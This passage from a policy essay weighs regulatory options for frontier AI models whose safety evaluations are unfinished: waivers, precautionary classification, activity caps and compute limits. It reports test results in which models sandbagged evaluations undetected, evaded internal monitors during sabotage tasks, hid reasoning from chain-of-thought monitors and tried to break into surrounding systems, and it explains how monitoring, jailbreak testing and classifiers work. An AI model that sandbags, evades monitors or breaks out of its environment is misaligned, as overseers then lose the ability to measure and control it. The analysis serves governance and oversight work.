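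The EPA considered the total far too high because its database could not change a registration from conditional to unconditional, even after a company had supplied everything required. Staff had also used the conditional label for other purposes, such as asking a company to strengthen the warnings on a product. GAO could not establish the true number. Officials said someone would have to go through the paper files for each registration to find it.

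GAO's more serious finding was that the EPA had no reliable way to tell whether companies had sent the missing data or whether its own staff had reviewed them. A pesticide could therefore stay on sale for years without anyone noticing that a study had never arrived. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, highlighted two of GAO's examples in *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess*. It reported that the maker of the weedkiller foramsulfuron had two years to submit studies of its effects on plants and still had not submitted any after ten. The maker of the insecticide acetamiprid sent its data on honeybees, but ten years later the EPA had not reviewed them.

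EPA officials told GAO that most conditional registrations were for new uses or for products similar to existing ones, which in the agency's view met the same safety standard as any other pesticide. They thought routine work, such as reviewing a company's request to change a product, would usually reveal missing data. They could recall late data leading to minor changes in a registration, but never to a cancellation. The EPA's records were too poor to show whether it had chosen well and the missing studies were rarely important, or whether nobody had read enough of them to find out.

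The groups GAO surveyed generally agreed that the conditional registration process needed improvement but disagreed about its value. Some credited it with bringing new products to market sooner, while others objected to selling products whose safety nobody had fully evaluated. NRDC's *New GAO Report Confirms Environmental Protection Agency Shortcomings in Protecting the Public* called for the EPA to immediately cancel every conditional registration with missing toxicity data. GAO's recommendations were more modest. For example, it recommended that product managers record in a uniform way when companies submitted data and when the agency reviewed them, a recommendation repeated in EPA's *Conditional Registration* (2014).

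Because the EPA has to make a formal decision, opponents can challenge it in court. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2017), a federal appeals court struck down the conditional registration of a silver-based antimicrobial for textiles because the agency lacked evidence that it served the public interest. The AI Office makes no such decision under the EU Code's exceptions, so a critic would have nothing comparable to challenge.

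### Anthropic's late evaluation

A developer can also miss its own deadline and explain afterwards. When Anthropic announced an update to its safety policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days late. It said it had used the extra days to improve the tests, and judged that the delay and several other departures from the policy had posed minimal risk.

Anthropic missed a deadline it had set itself, without a waiver from anyone, then judged the lapse harmless and chose to publish it. The three-day delay probably did make little difference, and disclosing small failures is more useful to outsiders than hiding them. But under the same procedure, Anthropic would also have judged the risk of a three-month delay.

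Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and updated it to lengthen the maximum interval between these evaluations from three months to six. A longer interval can improve safety if it gives staff time to test properly. The change also made future lapses less likely because a gap of between three and six months no longer counted as one.

In California, a similar lapse could now violate SB 53 if a large developer's framework contained a firm deadline, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer that sees the delay coming can amend its framework to change the deadline instead of asking for a waiver, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

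### The case for allowing waivers

The main argument for waivers is that the people who write a rule cannot anticipate every reason a test might go unfinished. If the only qualified laboratory burns down, a strict rule punishes a developer that did everything right. The argument is strongest when the developer did not cause the delay and cannot fix it, as with Andersen's clients, but it does not justify a waiver for a developer that gave its evaluator only three days.

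A model can also be needed urgently, for example to repair a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Article 46 allows for this kind of reasoning, but the urgency rarely justifies more than a limited release to the users who have the urgent need.

Waivers can also protect the rule. Regulators who have no lawful way to make an exception may stop enforcing the rule, and legislators may postpone it for everyone, as the EU did. A waiver for one company leaves the duty in place for the rest. Unlike deemed clearance, it also requires someone to make and sign a decision. But waivers protect the rule only if the regulator sometimes refuses them.

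### How exceptions become routine

Critics expect regulators' refusals of waivers to become rare. The developer asks for the waiver close to its release date, when the drawbacks of waiting are obvious and the danger of releasing is uncertain. If the regulator grants it and nothing bad happens, the next developer can cite that decision as a precedent, even though the first release may have gone well only by luck.

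The space shuttle Challenger is the best-known example. In 1985, after engineers found serious damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, NASA imposed a constraint that should have stopped further launches until it had dealt with the problem. The official responsible for the boosters then waived it for six launches in a row. On the next launch, Challenger's in January 1986, a seal failed and seven people died. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that senior officials responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

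Each waiver can look reasonable on its own while the total risk grows. Suppose every model released under a waiver has a 3% chance of a serious flaw that the missing test would have found. If regulators grant 12 waivers a year and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of those models has such a flaw is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. The 3% is invented, but at any realistic figure, a regulator that considers each application separately will miss this effect.

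The Andersen relief ended when the SEC said it would, as defenders of waivers can point out, but the SEC was dealing with a single event and had no reason to expect another large accounting firm to collapse the next year. The shortage of AI evaluators continues from one release to the next, which makes it more like the pesticide case. A regulator could watch for the same drift by publishing how many waivers it grants and refuses, and how many of the missing evaluations developers later complete on time.

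### Conditions for a waiver

An expiry date helps only if something happens when it passes. The pesticide deadlines had weak consequences because the EPA often did not know a company had missed one. The SEC's rule that sales must stop was stronger because the company itself lost sales. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, the equivalent would be to end customers' access on day 60 unless the evaluator has delivered a result. An expiry date cannot work for published weights, so a regulator should not grant a waiver for them.

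Publishing the waiver lets customers and researchers judge the risk for themselves. The SEC's cover-page warning is a good example. The EU Code requires less public disclosure, because developers explain a missing evaluator to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries of their reports, where necessary. But full disclosure might attract people who want to misuse the model, for example if the developer announces that nobody has tested whether it can help make nerve agents. The developer could instead disclose publicly that it has a waiver, when the waiver expires and what general type of test it covers, and give the details to the regulator.

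Safeguards during the waiver should address the risk that the missing evaluation would have measured. If the biological evaluation is unfinished, the developer could block detailed laboratory questions or apply the protections meant for a model known to be dangerous. The regulator can also refuse some applicants from the start, as the SEC did. A developer releasing its first powerful model would be an obvious candidate for refusal, as would one whose partial results already look bad.

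Liability gives the developer a reason to use the waiver carefully. A law could follow the SEC in providing that a waiver does not change the developer's responsibility for harm. It should probably also bar the developer from citing the waiver in court as proof that it acted reasonably. Liability would do less to prevent the worst outcomes, because even a large company could not pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic.

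Finally, someone other than the developer should decide whether to grant the waiver. The EU Code's exceptions and Anthropic's late evaluation both lack this protection. A government agency that publishes its reasons is the natural choice. Deciding on a waiver takes much less work than evaluating a model, which matters when the agency is short of staff.

The agency would need to hear from the evaluator as well as the developer. Each application could include a short statement in which the evaluator says what it has finished, what remains, and whether it had enough time and access. If the statement were compulsory, it would not look like a complaint.

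## Treating the untested model as dangerous

A developer that has no waiver and does not want to wait can use precautionary classification, which means treating the model as dangerous and releasing it under the safeguards its policy requires for dangerous models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this for major releases since 2025.

### How the classification works

The developer's policy first has to divide capabilities into levels and assign safeguards to each. Under Anthropic's policy in May 2025, a model moved from AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) protections to ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

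Suppose experts consider a model dangerous if it scores at least 60 out of 100 on a test, and a half-finished test puts it at 52, with a plausible range of 41 to 63. Under a policy that requires proof of danger, the developer can keep its ordinary safeguards, since nobody has shown that the model reaches 60. If the policy instead requires proof of safety, the developer must add stronger safeguards unless the whole range falls below 60, which it doesn't here. Unfinished tests usually leave a wide range, so under this policy they usually lead to stronger safeguards.

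Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the developer. It required Anthropic to apply the higher standard to any model that reached the threshold and to any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

A developer that treats the untested model as dangerous can release it without finishing the evaluation, because it would use the same safeguards whatever the result. This works only if those safeguards are strong enough for the worst plausible result, so the developer still has to rule out the need for stronger ones. Anthropic, for example, had to determine that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections before releasing it under ASL-3. A developer that has barely started testing can't make that determination.

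Treating an untested model as dangerous does not excuse the developer from an evaluation that the EU AI Act requires, or that the developer promised in a framework it must follow under California's SB 53.

### Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether it had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic also noted that a model's status takes longer to determine the closer it is to a threshold, which suggests that evaluations will most often go unfinished for models near a threshold, where the results matter most.

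The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous material as it appears. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic let vetted customers apply for exemptions and paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. It protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which would give security staff a better chance of noticing.

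Anthropic decided to build these protections after launching Sonnet 3.7, when it could see that a later model might need them. A developer that first considers precautionary classification in the week before release will probably have no such protections to apply.

In July 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, a High rating in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and described the rating as precautionary. Under OpenAI's framework, the rating required tighter security and safeguards against misuse before release. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the agent without definitive evidence, and for its outside testing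 and continuous monitoring.

The rating was easy to misread. Fortune (2025) reported that it meant the agent "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which OpenAI had not established.

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. It had found two earlier coding models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, very capable in cybersecurity but below High. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence that the new model reached High, but it could no longer rule that out, so it treated the model as High. Fortune (2026) listed the safeguards: safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities for trusted users, and enforcement that draws on intelligence about attackers. However, Sam Altman announced GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits" High in cybersecurity, and his post alone would have led readers to think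 the question was settled.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for its unreleased model Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based the statement on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

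OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the monitoring. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If the staff can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so a single task carries the same burden of proof as the classification.

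OpenAI kept testing, and by 1 September it was satisfied that Astra met the Critical threshold, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark that involves writing attack code for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, the model also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

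Astra is the best example here of precautionary classification working as intended. OpenAI applied the safeguards before it knew whether the provisional classification was right, and confirmed that it was less than four weeks later. Waiting for proof would have left the model under weaker controls for most of August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting its advanced cyber features to a small group.

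### When no adequate safeguards exist

For a model at the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The 2025 version contains no Critical standard, so OpenAI had none ready to apply when it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level.

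OpenAI paused part of the work, strengthened its controls and then continued on a smaller scale. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. In its release announcements, OpenAI calls Astra's safeguards sufficient under the framework but does not mention a completed revision. It may well have specified a standard internally, which would arguably satisfy the wording. But it would then have written the standard after seeing the model, while customers were waiting, and nobody outside the company could have checked it beforehand.

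Company policies are often vague about safeguards and pauses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that commitments to halt development are common, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause. The grades cover only what companies had written, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

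If the developer can't rule out a level of danger for which it has no adequate safeguards, it has to hold the model back, because calling the model dangerous would not make it safer to release.

### When the risk is the model's own behaviour

OpenAI's framework treats misuse and misalignment separately because they require different safeguards. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, won't stop a model from attacking another company's servers while trying to finish an ordinary task. To guard against misalignment, a developer can rely on evidence that the model follows instructions, supervise its actions, or design the system so that the model lacks the access it would need to cause harm.

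Protections against loss of control are less mature. Stelling and colleagues called the industry's measures "vastly underdeveloped" and found that companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Some of the measures also depend on the property that the missing test was supposed to measure. For example, a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought is a doubtful substitute for an unfinished test of whether the model hides its intentions.

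OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

OpenAI points out that these results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face attack, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and Astra may have recognised the simulation.

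A model may deliberately underperform on evaluations, which is known as sandbagging. To account for this, the framework suggests assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities. This helps the developer decide which capability level to assign the model, but it doesn't provide a safeguard.

The more dependable precaution is to limit what the model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and that it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. Such isolation is practical in a laboratory but much harder to keep after release, because customers want an agent that can use their email, files and code.

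### When the safeguards are untested

A developer that treats an untested model as dangerous has to determine whether its safeguards are adequate instead of whether the model is dangerous. This does not help if the safeguard tests are the ones it could not finish.

Anthropic's evidence for Opus 4 was incomplete in this respect. Before the launch, it paid outsiders to attack the new classifiers while they guarded Sonnet 3.7, a weaker model. The programme moved to Opus 4 once it was on sale. Attackers and testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic had identified fixes, and the company expected the first version of the safeguards to be imperfect. The earlier tests were still useful because the classifiers work separately from the model, but a jailbreak that gets mediocre advice from one model may get much better advice from a stronger one.

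OpenAI reported that in its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection, such as classifiers and action against suspicious accounts, would have to stop the roughly one in twelve that the model did not refuse. Without tests of all the layers together, nobody can tell how many dangerous requests would succeed.

### When the developer publishes the weights

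Once the weights are public, the developer's classifiers and monitoring no longer apply, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. In its policy in 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model to pass the required safeguard tests if the company released the model's weights or let untrusted users retrain it without restriction.

For a developer that publishes weights, treating the model as dangerous means not publishing them. It could offer the model through its own servers until the evaluation is complete, then publish the weights if the result is good.

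Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to protect against criminals, terrorists and most other attackers, but excluded state hackers who target the company specifically. If such a group stole the weights, it could run the model without the precautions on Anthropic's servers, as anyone could if the weights were published.

### Whether routine precaution makes testing pointless

Critics can object that a developer that always assumes its models are dangerous has no reason to find out whether they are. OpenAI's biology ratings lend this objection some support. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in response to uncertainty about that product, and a month later it gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating in almost identical words. By February 2026, the rating had become the default, and OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models".

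A provisional label can also let a company avoid duties that depend on a firm finding. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment because it had only treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model, without declaring it one.

Safeguards are expensive and can disrupt users' work, so the developer has a reason to finish the test and remove them if the model passes. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. It also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending their own systems. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if further tests cleared it.

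The strength of this incentive depends on the chance of a good result. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra safeguards cost $5 million a month, the model will be on sale for eight months, and finishing the test costs $4 million. Clearing the model at the start would save $40 million, so the test pays for itself if the chance of clearing the model is above 10%. That chance falls as models improve, and at 2% the developer would save money by leaving the test unfinished.

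OpenAI also expects to reuse many of its safeguards from one release to the next, so treating a tenth model as High in biology may add little cost. The reply is therefore convincing when the safeguards are new and costly, like Astra's, but weak for biology, where the companies have already built them.

A developer that treats an untested model as dangerous still needs tests that can rule out the next level up. OpenAI's work on Astra shows that these tests can be demanding. The developer also gives up knowledge about the lower level. If nobody finishes measuring how much a model helps novices, governments cannot judge how far to tighten controls on laboratories that sell DNA, and other developers cannot tell whether their own models need the same protection. A regulator could preserve some of that knowledge by accepting a precautionary classification only if the developer names the test that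 would settle the question and publishes a date for finishing it.

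## Limiting activity to what can be evaluated

Safeguards like Astra's restrict what an untested model will do for its users. A developer can also accept an activity cap, which limits how widely people use the model until testing catches up. For example, a company with a half-finished biology test could offer its model to 50 software firms for coding and admit more customers as the evaluator delivers results.

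A regulator could cap activity across a whole industry, based on how many evaluations the available evaluators can finish. Delays and waivers deal with one model at a time, so they do little about a years-long shortage of evaluators.

A policy is an activity cap only if its limit rises when evaluators finish more work. A company's policy of never selling to anonymous customers is a restriction but not an activity cap, because finishing a test would not change it.

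### What a cap can limit

| What the cap limits | How to measure it | How to enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models submitted | Number of models above a capability or computing threshold | A regulator issues a fixed number of evaluation places | Developers can bundle several models into one submission |
| Users | Verified people or organisations | The developer controls access, and auditors check its logs | One customer can run thousands of agents |
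| Permitted uses | Types of request | Classifiers block other requests | Attackers and defenders often need the same skill |
| Computing power for research | Share of the company's chip-hours | Auditors inspect the company's systems | The company can move work to outside firms |
| Internal agents | Number running at once | Software refuses to start more | Agents may find ways to run elsewhere |
| Speed at which new models help build successors | Days since training finished | Auditors review how staff use the model | Somebody has to decide which research counts |

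Deciding what counts as one model is difficult. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, OpenAI had to submit three versions of GPT-5.6 to the government: the powerful Sol, the mid-priced Terra and the cheap Luna. If all three count as one model, developers will put as many versions as they can into each family. If they count as three, the two weaker versions take evaluation slots that could go to another company's flagship. A regulator could require a full evaluation of the strongest version and a short check of the others.

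A company can cap its internal agents at the number it is able to supervise. Suppose five reviewers each use the full 30 minutes that OpenAI's monitoring rules allow for an alert, so they clear 10 alerts an hour. If one agent in 100 triggers an alert each hour, the reviewers can supervise 1,000 agents. With 1,200 agents, the number involved in the Hugging Face evaluation, two more alerts arrive each hour than the reviewers can clear. The number of reviewers and the alert rate are invented, but a company could measure both to set its cap.

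A developer that caps activity still has to complete the required evaluation, and may have to do so before even a limited release.

### How a queue builds up

An example with invented numbers illustrates the case for capping submissions. Suppose evaluators supply 12 team-weeks of work a month, about as much as three teams can do, and a full evaluation takes 8 team-weeks. They can then evaluate 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 models a month.

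If developers submit 2.5 models a month and evaluators can test 1.5, the queue grows by one model a month. After six months, six models are waiting, and a new arrival waits 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 months before anyone starts testing it. After a year the wait is eight months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

A cap of 1.5 submissions a month stops the backlog from growing but does not clear it. If a regulator introduces the cap after six months, six models are still waiting and each new submission still waits four months. The regulator could lower the cap to one model a month, but the backlog would then shrink by only half a model a month and take a year to clear. Introducing the cap before the queue forms is much better.

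A cap set exactly at capacity also leaves no room for evaluations that overrun or for several companies submitting at once. Suppose models arrive at random, all the teams work on one model at a time, and every evaluation takes the same effort. Queueing theory gives the average wait in months as

*ρ* / (2*μ*(1 − *ρ*)),

where *μ* is the number of models that evaluators can finish in a month and *ρ* is the share of that capacity in use. With *μ* = 1.5, a cap of 0.75 models a month gives an average wait of about 10 days. A cap of 1.2 gives 40 days, and 1.35 gives three months. At 1.5 the average wait grows without limit. Booking places in advance would help, since submissions would no longer arrive at random, but the regulator should still keep some capacity free.

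Capping submissions does not stop developers from training the extra model each month. The model waits inside the company instead of with the evaluator, and staff may use it in the meantime unless the cap also limits internal deployment.

A regulator under pressure may prefer to shorten evaluations. If each evaluation took 4.8 team-weeks, the same evaluators could finish 2.5 models a month and the queue would stop growing, but every model would get 40% less testing. A cap therefore has to specify how thorough each evaluation must be, as well as the number of models.

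### Sharing the places

If developers want 2.5 evaluations a month and evaluators can do 1.5, someone has to decide who gets a place.

First come, first served is simple and gives officials little chance to favour anyone. But it encourages developers to book places for models they have not finished, and evaluators may spend eight team-weeks on a minor model because its developer booked early. The regulator could charge a deposit that developers forfeit if they don't use their places, but a large company would hardly notice the cost.

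Ranking models by risk means evaluators first examine those where a missed danger would do the most harm. But nobody knows a model's risk before the evaluation, so the regulator would have to estimate it from the computing power used in training or the developer's own tests. A developer in a hurry might make its model look more dangerous to have it evaluated sooner. A lower-risk model could also wait forever if riskier ones keep arriving.

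An auction raises money for evaluators and gives places to the developers willing to pay the most for them. But a company's bid reflects the revenue it expects, and a model for rare diseases may earn much less than a shopping assistant. The money may also take years to increase capacity, because security clearances and expertise in biological weapons are slow to acquire.

With 18 evaluation places a year, the regulator might reserve three for small firms so that they aren't outbid or outranked. But a large company could then submit its model through a small partner. Scarce experts would also sometimes test models far less capable than the leading ones while a more dangerous model waits.

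Ranking models by risk, with a guaranteed maximum wait, is probably the best starting point because it uses scarce testing time well and leaves no one waiting indefinitely. The regulator could also reserve a few testing places if it checked who owned and trained each model and released unclaimed places after a month.

### The restricted releases of 2026

The closest real cases capped users or uses. In none of them did anyone publish a limit based on evaluation capacity.

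The closest example of this approach is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released on 26 June 2026 only to a small group of vetted partners, at the US government's request. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. TechCentral reported that OpenAI gave the authorities details of its partners.

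CAISI then ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. After more meetings, the administration permitted a wider release, and OpenAI launched all three versions publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls GPT-5.6 the first leading American model that the government cleared through such a process.

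This did cap the number of users, and the government lifted the cap after more testing. But OpenAI moved from a few partners to the general public in under two weeks without publishing what test result would trigger each increase, and the meetings may have mattered as much as the tests.

A limited release can also provide evidence. According to Telegraph India's *Sol searching*, OpenAI said it chose a phased rollout partly because benchmarks cannot cover every way people might use Sol or combine it with other tools. Vetted partners can reveal accidents and unexpected uses, but they reveal much less about deliberate misuse because the developer has chosen people unlikely to attempt it.

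The restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were less like a true cap. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to comply with the export control order of 12 June, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals. A developer that may have to restrict its users should build identity checks in advance.

On 26 June, Anthropic said that the government had let it restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. It could not yet restore Fable 5, although both products use the same underlying model and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if the main concern was who had access. By early July the government had agreed to let Fable 5 return too.

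These limits were only loosely connected to evaluation. According to thezvi in *AI #173*, the administration said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed a jailbreak, a condition thezvi considered impossible to meet. A model that can write secure code can also recognize insecure code, so thezvi saw no way to remove the offensive skill and keep the defensive one. Any cap on permitted uses has the same problem. Limiting who can use the model avoids some of it, because trusted defenders can keep access to the full skill.

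OpenAI combined both methods in September when it limited Astra's advanced cyber features to a small group. It had already confirmed the danger, so more testing of the model's abilities would not have led it to lift the limit, though better safeguards might have. The same design would work as an activity cap if a developer withheld a feature until testing of it was finished.

### Waiting periods before a model helps build the next one

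In its planned trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, people get time to study the model, and staff can still use it for safety and security research if Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

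Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models with "significantly greater" capabilities, and a qualified agency could substantially extend it. He compares the mechanism to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, projects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The later milestone probably slips further because the wait applies again to each new model.

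These are median results from a model with very wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. A developer could weaken Amodei's version by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Anthropic's trial binds only Anthropic. Still, Lifland expected even the 14-day wait, if kept up, to have a larger effect than the six-week pretraining delay, whose effect he estimated at only two or three days.

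Either wait can end before the evaluation is finished. In the queue example, a new model waits four months for an evaluator, so a 90-day period would expire about a month before testing began. Amodei's proposed agency could prevent this by extending the wait until the evaluation was complete. Anthropic could voluntarily make the wait last 14 days or until the tests finish, whichever is later.

Enforcement is the other weakness. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, compares the 14-day rule to written instructions that a coding agent can ignore, and objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. The criticism is fair for a voluntary trial. Much AI research improves both safety and capability. For example, a better method of catching a model's mistakes also makes the model more useful.

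An outside auditor could check the rule by reading records of what staff asked the new model to do. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project considers this feasible with some practice, but recommends dropping the exceptions for safety work if companies exploit them. To do this, the evaluators now inside the companies would need more complete access than thezvi believes they have.

The same article proposes a much longer limit, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In December 2026, for example, staff could use a model from March but not one from September. The public might then get a new model months before its developer could use it for research, the reverse of the usual order. The delay would give society time to notice problems before the model influenced its successors, but it would not protect the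 first customers.

### Limiting computing power or blocking training

Waiting periods slow one route to more capable models. Amodei is also open to limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities. Johnson reports that he prefers blocking the training and deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until their safeguards catch up, because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A company that improves its safeguards can continue, whereas a computing limit would restrict it equally however careful it was.

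Amodei would leave the thresholds to an expert agency and has not proposed values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested something similar on the same day. Under their plan, a company would have to show that it could handle the risks of each tier of capability before moving to it, and the first thing to establish would be whether people could monitor the model. UA.News notes that Altman and Brockman did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

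The AI Futures Project suggests more detailed computing limits, under which companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results and code they publish. A company with 1 million chips could then use the equivalent of 50,000 for capabilities research. Publishing removes much of the reason to disguise capabilities work as safety work, since competitors would get the results for free.

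Auditors would check whether the work for customers was real. The proposal also bans companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, because a company could otherwise pay an outside firm to generate training data with its model and then buy the data back. The government would measure capabilities to see whether the limits were working. A company might train its models to do badly on those measurements, but the group thinks auditors could detect this by retraining a model on research tasks and reviewing how the company had trained it.

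As a stopgap, the government could raise the customer share to 100%, which would pause frontier training while customers kept the existing models. Some progress would continue, because companies could still prepare data in advance and researchers could find ways to run models more cheaply.

In the same article, the group said a limit on risk would be the ideal system if governments could run it competently. Outside assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government might cap it at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. That limit is very loose. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month and the risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe within a year would be 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%. The group offered the 1% figure as an example of what might be achievable during very rapid progress, and acknowledged that aviation regulators demand far lower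 risks.

Lifland now disagrees with Amodei about which method to use first. He prefers limits on computing power for research, and cites a later article in which the group argues against basing the pace on safety cases for now. A safety case is a developer's structured argument that its model is safe enough. The earlier article had already identified the main problem, which is that companies would pressure the assessors and a biased judgement would be hard to prove.

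A regulator can enforce a limit on research computing by having an auditor count chip-hours, without knowing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. To block training at a capability threshold, the regulator needs reliable measurements of both the model and its safeguards, which may be missing when an evaluation is unfinished. Blocking training therefore increases the demand for evaluations, while limiting research computing should eventually reduce it by slowing the arrival of new models.

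Computing limits are cruder, however. The AI Futures Project expects a constant percentage limit to provide most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels, when slowing down is less valuable. Such a limit also does not respond specifically to a model that behaves badly in a test. The two methods could work together, with a computing limit as the default and more computing power for companies whose evaluations are complete and satisfactory. That would preserve the incentive Amodei wants while preventing companies from using an overloaded evaluator as an excuse to proceed.

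A government would also need legal authority. The AI Futures Project believes the US could impose some limits with little preparation. A commenter on its blog replied that no existing statute explicitly mentions computing allocations or capability caps, which leaves broad emergency laws. The Supreme Court read one of these laws narrowly in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, holding that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise peacetime tariffs. A lasting cap would be much safer from legal challenge if Congress enacted it.

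### Whether fewer users means less harm

Critics can object that harm may not fall in proportion to the number of users. Let *q* be the chance that any one user causes a catastrophe with the model, and *n* the number of users. If users act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With an invented *q* of 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 1% for 1,000 users, 63% for 100,000 and more than 99.9% for a million. Cutting a million users to half a million would still leave the chance above 99%. A user cap meant to prevent even one disaster therefore has to be very low.

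Vetting customers lowers the chance of harm more than modestly reducing their number. If checks lowered *q* to one in a million, the chance for 1,000 users would fall to about 0.1%. For harms that accumulate, such as fraud, halving the number of users might roughly halve the damage, so a looser cap could be worthwhile.

The formula does not apply to every danger. If the unfinished test concerns whether a model will attack outside systems on its own, one trusted customer running 5,000 agents may be riskier than 5,000 people asking questions. In that case, the developer should limit the number of agents and what they can reach.

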